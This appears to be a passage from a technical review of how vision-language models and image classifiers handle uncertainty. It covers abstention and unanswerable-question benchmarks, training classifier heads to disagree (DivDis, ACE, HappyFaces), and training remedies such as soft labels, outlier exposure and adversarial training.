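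The simplest alternative to measuring a model's confidence is to let it decline to answer. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) tested this in May 2025 with six models: Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen 2 7B, three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (3B, 7B and 72B) and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini.

The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet classes that match CIFAR-10 classes, damaged with Gaussian noise, blur, pixelation or PixMix, which mixes in other patterns. The models had to sort the pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, although deer and horses never appeared because ImageNet has no exact match for them. One version of the prompt only asked for a class. The other also told the model to return "unknown" if it found an image very ambiguous and could not classify it confidently.

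Without the extra sentence, accuracy fell as the damage increased. Llama 3.2 labelled a very noisy picture of a cat "dog", while GPT-4o-mini replied that none of the classes applied. With the sentence, all six models answered "unknown" for that picture. Across the whole set, the models declined to label more images as the damage increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher, nearly perfect in several cases.

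In a second test, the models had to reject pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes. The test used 1,800 valid photographs and 1,200 invalid ones, all from ImageNet. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97.4% of the invalid photographs, and its precision of 0.964 implies that it wrongly rejected only about 44 valid ones. Llama 3.2 failed to reject 28% of the invalid photographs.

The older models performed well only with certain prompts. Qwen 2 7B rejected 21.5% of the out-of-class pictures when it had to answer at once, 75.7% when it could reason first and 91.7% when it had to describe the picture first. GPT-4o-mini rejected about 97% under all three prompts.

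### Where permission fails

Wang and Nalisnick repeated the second test with 1,000 heart traces (ECGs), half of them normal and half abnormal, and 500 meaningless line drawings. GPT-4o-mini rejected every drawing, but it also rejected about 889 of the 1,000 real traces (calculated from its precision of 0.360). Qwen 2 7B rejected 99.4% of the drawings and almost none of the traces.

The published scores don't show whether Qwen 2 is better at reading heart traces (ECGs), because they count only which pictures each model rejected, not whether Qwen 2 labelled the accepted traces correctly. The prompt allowed "unknown" for any trace that the model could not classify as normal or abnormal, so a model that can't read ECGs should reject them all.

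The third test used 5,000 pictures from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models could choose one of four shapes or "unknown". Wang and Nalisnick grouped the pictures by the share of volunteers who agreed on the most popular shape (above 75%, 50–75% and below 50%). The models chose that shape less often as agreement fell, and allowing them to decline helped only marginally.

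Part of this fall is unavoidable. If fewer than half of the volunteers chose the most popular shape, a different answer from a model may be just as reasonable. The failure to abstain is more informative, because it means the models did not identify which galaxies people found doubtful. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models have too little information about galaxies to detect what is unclear.

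### Twenty captions as a measure of doubt

"Unknown" is a yes-or-no signal, so Wang and Nalisnick also looked for a score that varies with the degree of doubt. They had each model write 20 captions for the same picture, with random sampling. Another network turned each caption into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning. The diversity score is

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all 190 pairs of captions,

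where cos is 1 for captions with the same meaning. Suppose ten captions describe a bird and ten describe a boat, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.4 between the groups. There are 90 pairs within groups and 100 between them, so D is 1 − (90 + 40)/190, or 0.32. If all 20 captions agreed, it would be 0.

On the damaged photographs, diversity rose with the damage and was higher for the pictures that the models declined. A tester could therefore use diversity to predict, without any labels, whether letting a model decline will work. It correctly predicted the failure on galaxies, where diversity and the agreement between repeated answers both stayed flat as the volunteers' disagreement grew. But a tester can't tell from flat diversity alone whether the pictures are clear or the model doesn't understand them. To find out, the tester needs some pictures for which the level of human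 disagreement is known.

Caption diversity measures doubt about what a picture shows, not about which of the listed classes fit it, so the score should also miss two standard cases in this kind of testing. A good model would describe the teapot as a teapot all 20 times, so diversity would be low even though the picture belongs to none of the classes. It would also describe a sparrow on a bicycle's handlebars consistently, even though two classes fit.

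### Questions without a supported answer

The closest equivalent of an out-of-class image is a multiple-choice question without its correct option. MM-UPD is a collection of such questions, each paired with a solvable version. According to *Dr. No* (2026), "dual accuracy" counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the other. A model that always answers or always abstains therefore scores zero.

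The text of the pairs can still reveal which questions are answerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal representation of the MM-UPD questions and options, without the pictures. It predicted with 90% accuracy which questions were answerable. They built their own set, VAD-R, from unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable. In most of the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail is hidden or too small to make out, such as the number on a distant billboard.

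He and Chen tested each model in two ways in September 2026. They first asked the question, then asked in a separate run whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image.

| Model | Unanswerable questions: abstained when simply asked | Unanswerable questions: recognised when asked to judge | Answerable questions: recognised when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
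| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 93.3% |

The models rarely abstained unprompted, although they could recognise most of the unanswerable questions. However, a model can also achieve a high recognition rate by rejecting nearly every question. Claude-Haiku-4.5 judged 62% of the answerable questions to be unanswerable too, while GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B separated the two groups well.

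The test has only 300 questions. The three closed models are small, cheap versions, so their scores are not the best their companies could achieve. Qwen models wrote the questions, checked them and judged the direct answers, which could favour the Qwen model in the table. One person audited 100 of the questions and found 93 correctly annotated.

Larger models behaved similarly in April 2026. Madhusudhan and colleagues made exam questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of a figure or rewriting the question. Each cell gives the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

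| Model | Standard prompt | Also asked for confidence from 1 to 5 | Warned about wrong answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 39.0% | 37.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% | 8.3% | 18.2% | 22.5% |

Asking for a confidence score made the models abstain more often, so measuring confidence changes the behaviour being tested. With both additions, the score on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 68.3% to 60.8% for GPT-5. Any published abstention rate for a vision-language model therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

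### Pictures with two readings

Bistable pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, test whether a model mentions both readings, as it ideally should. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) used the famous drawing and 50 new pictures designed to switch between the two animals when rotated by 90 degrees. A model can't have memorised the new ones. The main tests covered five models from the open LLaVA family.

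The prompt asked for every animal in the image. For each new picture that switched between "duck" and "rabbit", the researchers found the angle at which the two were equally likely as the first word. Near that angle, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave only about 10% probability to replies naming more than one animal, compared with at least 98% for control pictures showing a duck and a rabbit side by side. The model can list two animals, but it treats the ambiguous picture as a single object and names one. Its written reply therefore doesn't show the even split in its token probabilities.

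Adding the hint "It starts with 'r'" to the prompt made "rabbit" much more likely for the ambiguous drawing, but had almost no effect on a picture that showed only a duck. Testers should therefore keep hints out of their prompts, or use opposite hints to test whether a picture supports both readings.

In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) found that features for both readings were active in LLaVA-1.6-7B's vision network for 50 of 69 bistable pictures. The choice between them seems to happen later, in the language model. Both studies used small open models, so neither shows how a current frontier model would describe such a picture.

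### HumblePRM

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained models to abstain on pictures with one safe and one unsafe reading, such as unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. They wrote templates for ten kinds of ambiguity, with slots for the subject, setting, lighting and camera angle. Each template ended with an instruction to keep the nature of the scene ambiguous. They alternated between three image generators so that no single generator's style would mark a picture as ambiguous. Language models then wrote a request for each picture, such as "How should I store this long term?", where a confident answer would be harmful if the unsafe reading were true.

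The training relies on a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a reply instead of only the outcome. Every reply has three steps: a description of the picture, a judgment of whether the evidence is sufficient, and the response. The reward model, built on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, learned from 3,000 such replies, half of them with a deliberate error in either the description or the judgment. If yₖ records whether step k is correct, its training loss is

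L = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | picture, request, steps 1 to k).

A reply that misdescribes the capsules and then reasons correctly is labeled (0, 1, 0), while one that describes them correctly but declares them safe is labeled (1, 0, 0). Reddy and colleagues trained a baseline reward model on only the last label, which is 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish these errors.

They then trained Qwen 3.5 2B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B by reinforcement learning. Each model generated four replies to each request, and training favoured the ones with higher rewards. They tested the trained models on 931 picture-request pairs, taken from an existing safety benchmark, that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had all classified as ambiguous. GPT-5.4 judged the replies under two sets of instructions.

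| Model and training | Abstained because of ambiguity, first instructions | Abstained because of ambiguity, second instructions | Needless abstention on clear, safe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen, outcome only | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, HumblePRM | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.84% |
| Gemma, untrained | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.17% |
| Gemma, outcome only | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.25% |
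| Gemma, HumblePRM | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.76% |

Both models abstained most often with HumblePRM, under both sets of instructions. It caused fewer needless abstentions than the baseline for Qwen and slightly more for Gemma. Accuracy on a separate benchmark of clear situations was about the same with either reward model.

The size of the gain is much less certain because it depends on the judge's instructions. The judge counted at least 250 of untrained Qwen's 931 replies as abstentions due to ambiguity under the first set of instructions but not under the second. Outcome-only training made Gemma look worse under the first set and better under the second. Reddy and colleagues also did not repeat the evaluation with different random seeds.

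Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the ambiguity labels or the judge's decisions against human annotators, and that GPT-5.4 both helped to select the test pairs and scored the replies. One of their examples suggests that the selection is too broad. It pairs a clear picture of cardboard boxes in a warehouse with a request for advice on the financial product supposedly named in the image. The picture has one obvious reading, and the request doesn't fit it. The models may therefore have learned from HumblePRM to notice missing evidence in general, which is useful, but the results don't show how they respond to pictures in which people see two different things.

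## How to test a classifier whose training labels fit two concepts

A clear picture can still have no settled label if the training labels fit two concepts equally well and the picture matches only one of them. The uncertainty is then about what the classes mean, whereas the sparrow on the handlebars is ambiguous even to someone who knows exactly what "bird" and "bicycle" mean.

The company Aligned AI built a dataset called HappyFaces to study this problem. Every image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". A network could reach perfect accuracy on these images by learning to read either the faces or the words.

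| | The word is "HAPPY" | The word is "SAD" |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling face | Labelled "happy"; both readers answer "happy" | No label; the face reader answers "happy", the text reader "sad" |
| Unsmiling face | No label; the face reader answers "sad", the text reader "happy" | Labelled "sad"; both readers answer "sad" |

The confidence of a single trained network can't show that its training labels fit two concepts. A network that learned to read the text can be as confident on a smiling face with the word "SAD" as it was on the training images, because the letters are clear. It can also be perfectly calibrated on new images from the training source. Averaging several networks helps little if they all learned the easier feature. The uncertainty is epistemic because the developer could reduce it by saying which concept was intended, but more labelled images of the same two kinds would not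 reduce it.

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* (Leask, Armstrong and Gorman) illustrates the problem with an apocryphal story about a system trained on photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty forests under cloud. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a documented case. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain and then miss the patients who still need one.

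A tester who suspects a particular pair of features can collect images for all four cells of the table and report the accuracy in each. The lowest of the four is called worst-group accuracy. A pair that nobody suspected is harder to notice. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use "model splintering" to describe how features or concepts shift as the world changes. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, is to take a concept defined in a narrow training context and extend it safely to a more general one.

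### The HappyFaces rules and scores

In HappyFaces, the developer must train two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The developer gets the labelled images and a set of unlabelled images showing all four combinations of expression and word. The training program may use the unlabelled images but may have no information, direct or indirect, about which combination any of them shows. A validation set has equal numbers of each combination, and Aligned AI kept back a similar test set.

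The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. A method that needs fewer conflicts is more useful, because a deployed system might meet only a few before it has to act. The benchmark therefore has two scores:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate;
- the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, where 1 is perfect.

When Aligned AI released the benchmark, its own method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over the whole range. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a method can score 0.75 without separating the features. For example, if both classifiers rely on the text, they score 100% on words and 50% on expressions. An average of 0.903 is about 61% of the way from 0.75 to 1. No method that relies on conflicts between the features can average 1, since there are no conflicts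 at a mix rate of 0%.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn's method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Each head produces its own prediction.

1. **Fit the labels.** Every head learns to classify the labelled images correctly.
2. **Separate the heads.** On the unlabelled images, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives no clue to another's.
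3. **Ask a person.** The program finds the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, asks for their labels and keeps the head that gets the most right.

The first two steps minimise a single loss:

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

L(fᵢ) is head i's ordinary classification loss on the labelled images. The last term compares how often head i gives each answer on the unlabelled images with an expected distribution p(y), usually the class shares in the labelled set. It stops a head from giving every unlabelled image the same answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and the middle term is the mutual information between two heads' answers a and b,

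MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

Suppose the unlabelled set has 25 images of each combination of face and text. With base-2 logarithms, a head that uses the face and a head that uses the text have a mutual information of zero, because their answers are independent. Two heads that use the text have a mutual information of one bit, and so do a text head and a head that always gives the opposite answer. DivDis does not simply reward disagreement, because the opposite head would disagree on every image while still relying on the text.

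The third step uses a person's time well because their answer can settle how to classify all later images, while an answer given when a system abstains on a single image settles only that image. Choosing the images by disagreement matters because, at a mix rate of 10%, 16 randomly chosen images would include no conflict about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Until the person answers, the system can abstain wherever the heads disagree.

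### What DivDis achieved

Lee, Yao and Finn removed every conflicting image from the labelled part of several datasets. In Waterbirds, for example, which consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, this left only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The other rows of the table use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. DivDis had two heads and queried 16 labels.

| Intended label | Feature that always matched it | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, DivDis |
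|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" | Smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |

Most of the gain comes from training the heads to differ rather than from the extra labels. When the researchers trained two networks independently on the bird images and used the same labels to choose between them, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%.

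The gain on chest X-rays was much smaller. The AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung rose from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and hardly changed for those with one. Some labelled patients had no drain, so ordinary training already included examples that separated the two features.

### How often the features conflict

DivDis assumes that the two concepts are independent in the unlabelled images. When the classes are equally common, this is true only at a mix rate of 50%. At 10%, a correct face classifier and a correct text classifier give the same answer on 90 of every 100 images, and their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Training can then lower the loss by making the heads give different answers on images where the face and word match, which makes at least one head wrong on those images.

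D-BAT, which *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced at about the same time, has a different ideal rate. It trains its classifiers one after another and minimises the average over unlabelled images of

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class 0. This loss is zero only if the two classifiers confidently disagree on every image, so it suits a mix rate of 100%.

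Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Each method was most accurate at its ideal rate, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Tuning the weight on disagreement did not make up the loss.

Aligned AI's later method, ACE, trains a classifier's heads to disagree on only some of the images. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) describes a version with two heads. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%. From 1,000 unlabelled images, the program then picks the 50 most likely to get "happy" from the first head and "sad" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. If the heads give an image probabilities of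 0.8 and 0.3 for "happy", its score for the first group is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. The program trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those 100 images, but does not train them to disagree on the other 900.

Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss as long as the bound for each kind of conflict is no higher than the true rate of that conflict. They compared the methods on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a 10% bound was best at a mix rate of 10%. ACE with a 50% bound was best at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates.

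They also used the original Waterbirds data, in which about 5% of the labelled birds are on the "wrong" background. The table shows how accurately the methods recognised the bird and the background when they had only bird labels.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
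| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE outperforms DivDis most clearly at recognising the background, the concept that was not labelled. Its lead in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the variation between DivDis's training runs. The 50% bound also happens to suit this dataset, because about half of the unlabelled birds are on the other background.

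A developer who doesn't know the mix rate can run ACE with several bounds and keep the highest bound that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-out images. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs. But Daniels and colleagues used the true mix rates and the test results to decide what counted as a sharp rise, so nobody knows how well it would work on new data. They report no HappyFaces scores, so ACE can't be compared directly with Aligned AI's earlier method.

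### Can designers smuggle in the answer?

Someone who knows how HappyFaces works could crop each picture, train one classifier on the face and another on the word, and score well without solving the general problem. Aligned AI asks entrants not to do this. Critics have pointed out that safety engineers working on a real product would be expected to use such knowledge. Aligned AI agrees, but describes the benchmark as a toy model of a monitor that would run on top of the product and help its engineers when features that occurred together in training unexpectedly stop doing so. If so, the rule against cropping makes sense, because engineers cannot crop out a feature they have not thought of.

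Researchers can also use knowledge of the features when they choose the unlabelled images. For the X-ray experiment, Lee, Yao and Finn selected unlabelled scans so that those with and without a drain were equally common, which required knowing that drains mattered. A hospital that did not know this would have to use whatever mixture its scanners produced.

Lee, Yao and Finn found that accuracy on held-out labelled images was a good guide for choosing DivDis's settings on the original Waterbirds data. Daniels and colleagues expect this to fail when the two features always match, since a classifier that reads the face and one that reads the text would then both be perfect on the held-out images. Tuning on labelled images where the features conflict gives the method information it is not supposed to have. ACE avoids this by tuning with its own loss on held-out images, which needs no labels for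 the unlabelled set.

### When there are more than two concepts

Even the HappyFaces labels fit more than two concepts. They leave two cells of the table open, and there are four ways to fill them. A classifier could be a face reader or a text reader, or it could output "happy" if either cue is happy, or only if both are. If a person labels an image of a smiling face and the word "SAD" as "sad", that rules out the face reader and the "either" rule. To separate the text reader from the "both" rule, the person would also have to label an image of an unsmiling face and the word "HAPPY".

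Real images have many more features. Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on collages of four small pictures, all of which matched the label in training. With four heads, the best head for each picture was 99.4% accurate on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained directly on each feature reached 68.7% on the photographs, so DivDis almost entirely missed a feature that can be learned. The features were also independent in the unlabelled collages, which is the easiest case for DivDis. ACE has a separate difficulty, because the number of ways heads can disagree grows from 2 with two heads to 14 with four and 1,022 with ten.

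Benoit and colleagues object more generally that a flexible enough network can fit the training labels and still label the new images in any way, and 100 new images with two classes allow 2¹⁰⁰ labellings. They prove that for 1,000 images there can be 1,999 classifiers such that no two agree on more than half of the images and none is right on more than half. Disagreement between heads therefore does not prove that the labels fit two meaningful concepts. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may also disagree because of unrelated features.

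In practice, the methods depend on meaningful features being easier for a network to learn than arbitrary ones, and which features are easy to learn varies between networks. Benoit and colleagues found a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the best and second-best choice of architecture and pre-training. Adding heads did not close the gap. In one test on birds, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. The best network also changed with the unlabelled images. On one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. On another, it reached 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the ResNet-18.

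Disagreement between classifiers can also be used to test for harmful changes in the data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to stay accurate on familiar images while disagreeing with the original classifier on new ones. Such a test can warn a developer that the original classifier's answers on the new images are poorly supported, without having to find the concept that the labels were meant to teach.

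## How to train classifiers on what the tests reveal

Developers can change how they train a classifier that fails a stress test, but the right change depends on how it failed. A network that is overconfident about an ambiguous image, such as the sparrow on the handlebars, needs different training from one that labels a teapot a bird.

| Failure | Remedy | What the network learns to output |
|---|---|---|
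| One confident answer on an ambiguous image | Soft labels, or ambiguous training images | Probabilities that match people's answers |
| Confidence on an out-of-class image | Outlier exposure | Equal probabilities on sample outliers |
| Confidence far from the training data | Training on noise | Equal probabilities on noise |
| Errors on attacked images | Adversarial training, or training that lowers confidence | The right class, or nearly equal probabilities |
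| Errors on hard clear images | Altered training images, or pretraining on more images | The right class |

Two remedies from earlier sections, HumblePRM for vision-language models and training classifiers to disagree, also belong on this list.

Most of the researchers who proposed these remedies cite a stress test as a motive. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) cites the fooling images of 2014. Hein and colleagues cite them too, along with confident answers in a medical diagnosis task. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) responds to an earlier remedy's failure against new kinds of attack. Peterson and colleagues point to the poor results of accurate networks on new photographs and attacked images. Weiss and colleagues are the exception, because they trained on ambiguous images solely so that their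 test images would not be unfamiliar as well as ambiguous.

### Soft labels

Suppose 60% of people call a picture "bird" and 40% call it "bicycle". The training loss with this soft label is

−0.6 log p(bird) − 0.4 log p(bicycle).

The table compares it with the loss for the single label "bird", for a network that gives boat no probability.

| Probabilities of bird and bicycle | Loss, single label | Loss, 60/40 label |
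|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.69 and 0.31 (difference between logits doubled) | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.58 |

A network can always lower its loss on the single label by stretching its logits, but on the soft label, stretching them beyond the 60/40 split raises the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − qₖ, where p is the prediction and q is the label, so the slope is zero and training stops adjusting the logits when the prediction matches people's answers.

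Peterson and colleagues had people's answers only for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so they trained eight kinds of network on those images, 9,000 at a time, and tested them on the 50,000 images normally used for training. They trained control networks on the same images with a single label for each.

| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, people's labels | Log loss, single labels | Log loss, people's labels |
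|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

ImageNet-Far contains relatives of CIFAR-10's classes, such as gazelles labelled "deer" and zebras labelled "horse". Another tester might want a classifier to reject a zebra, so it is hard to judge how much the accuracy gain on this set matters. On held-out CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on people's labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right, which is a more useful result for graceful failure.

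Any method that softens labels might have the same effect. To check, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued their training in several ways. One was mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions. For example, a blend of 70% bird picture and 30% boat picture gets the label 0.7 bird and 0.3 boat. The table gives the log loss for a DenseNet. The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a set that other researchers collected to imitate CIFAR-10.

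| Labels for further training | Held-out images, people's labels | Held-out images, single labels | New photographs, single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| People's answers, averaged over each class | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| People's answers for each image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| A single label drawn from those answers on each pass | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

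Mixup achieved most of the improvement in matching people's answers without requiring developers to collect any, but its share of the improvement varied between networks. For VGG, mixup reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.47, while training on people's answers reduced it to 0.34. Training on people's answers slightly raised the DenseNet's loss against single labels on held-out images, so a developer who checks only those labels could miss the benefit.

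The last row is useful to anyone whose software accepts only one label per image. Collecting the answers can cost less than it did for CIFAR-10H. Most of people's uncertainty came from about 30% of the images, so a developer could collect a few answers for every image and many more for the ones people are unsure about.

### Adding ambiguous images to the training set

Soft labels help only if the training set contains ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues compared networks trained only on ordinary images with networks trained on a mix of ordinary images and ambiguous ones from their generator, AmbiGuess.

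| Measure | Digits, ordinary only | Digits, mixture | Clothing, ordinary only | Clothing, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-pair accuracy on ambiguous images | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Top-2 accuracy on ambiguous images | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 97.42% | 96.98% | 88.37% | 88.43% |

On digits, the ordinary error rate rose from 2.58% to 3.02%, about a sixth more errors, although they call the loss in ordinary accuracy negligible. The gain is also less certain than it looks because the same generator made the training and test images.

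The loss of accuracy on ordinary images was much larger in an experiment with photographs. Sanders and colleagues trained one network on SQUID-E's video frames and another on the same number of ordinary event photographs. Training on the frames raised accuracy on other frames from 61% to 70% but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93% to 71%. They did not report results for a network trained on both kinds of image, which might have avoided much of this loss.

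Training on the frames did not improve calibration either. With label smoothing, which slightly softens every label, the calibration error was 0.52 after training on frames and 0.46 after training on ordinary photographs. One likely reason is that each training frame has a single label, the event in its video, even if the frame shows almost nothing. Training therefore rewards a good guess but not low confidence on an unclear frame.

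### Outlier exposure

A network that trains only on birds, bicycles and boats is never rewarded for spreading its probability over a teapot. Outlier exposure adds that reward. The developer collects sample outliers, which are pictures outside the known classes, and minimises

average of −log p(correct class) on valid images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ on sample outliers,

where K is the number of classes and λ, which was 0.5 for images, sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. For the teapot with logits of 4, 1 and 0 it is 2.40, and equal probabilities would reduce it to 1.10.

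Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks with this loss for a few epochs. As training outliers, they used tiny photographs from the web for the CIFAR networks and ImageNet-22K without its 1,000 standard classes for the networks that classify larger pictures. They then tested softmax confidence as a rejection score on other sets of outliers. The table gives the share of valid images that each network rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the outliers.

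| Training classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Including the outliers from the start of training took longer but worked even better, with an error rate of 4.26% and a false rejection rate of 6.15%.

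The choice of sample outliers matters more than their number. Training with 50,000 of the tiny photographs worked almost as well as training with the full collection. But using CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network, and training images with added noise taught the network to recognise only that noise. Outliers from an image generator were also much less useful than real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a "reject" class, which had given mixed results with the fooling images. They found it less effective than training for equal probabilities.

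### Lowering confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues generate noise images instead of collecting outliers. They make half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random noise, then blur them all. Their simpler method, CEDA, penalises the network's highest log-probability on each noise image. The stronger method, ACET, first changes each noise image's pixel values by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find a nearby image that the network classifies with high confidence, then trains the network to be less confident on that image.

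On CIFAR-10, CEDA and ACET both reduced average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. When an attacker optimised the noise to raise confidence, the average was 1.000 with ordinary training, 0.985 with CEDA and 0.112 with ACET. CEDA had lowered confidence on particular noise images but not on the images close to them. Neither method made the network less accurate.

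ACET also makes scaling up the input less effective at producing high confidence, but the protection depends heavily on the dataset. The median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but only from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, and it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

### Do the gains extend to other outliers?

The two groups of researchers tested some of the same combinations of datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC of softmax confidence before and after the special training. The groups used different networks, so the changes in AUROC are more informative than the individual values.

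| Classifier | Images to reject | Outlier exposure | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.918 → 0.984 | 0.850 → 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 → 0.933 | 0.856 → 0.852 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.714 → 0.869 | 0.710 → 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 → 0.757 | 0.718 → 0.720 |

Both methods work well on images of house numbers, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR. ACET does as well on them as outlier exposure, although it trains only on noise. On photographs of objects similar to those in CIFAR, training on noise does not help, and training on real outliers helps the CIFAR-10 network but not the CIFAR-100 one. Outlier exposure also helped little when a network that classifies 365 kinds of scene was tested on 69 other kinds, raising the AUROC only from 0.615 to 0.631.

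Sample outliers don't have to resemble the images a classifier should reject if those images are obviously different from the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as sample outliers, and its false rejection rate in a test with icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

To reject near outliers, a classifier seems to need training on similar images. The Tiny ImageNet network, which was trained to recognize 200 of ImageNet's classes, improved from 0.728 to 0.979 at rejecting the other 800 after training on sample outliers. Those samples came from the larger ImageNet collection, so they probably resembled the test outliers far more closely than developers could expect in deployment. A developer whose classifier must reject bats and motorcycles should therefore train it on similar lookalikes and test it on different ones, after checking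 that neither set contains birds or bicycles.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst small change to each image. If w stands for the network's weights, the goal is

min over w of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of −log p(correct class | x + δ) ].

For each batch of images, the program searches for the changes δ that most increase the loss, then trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. In a common variant, half of each batch stays unaltered, which protects accuracy on clean images but usually makes the network less robust.

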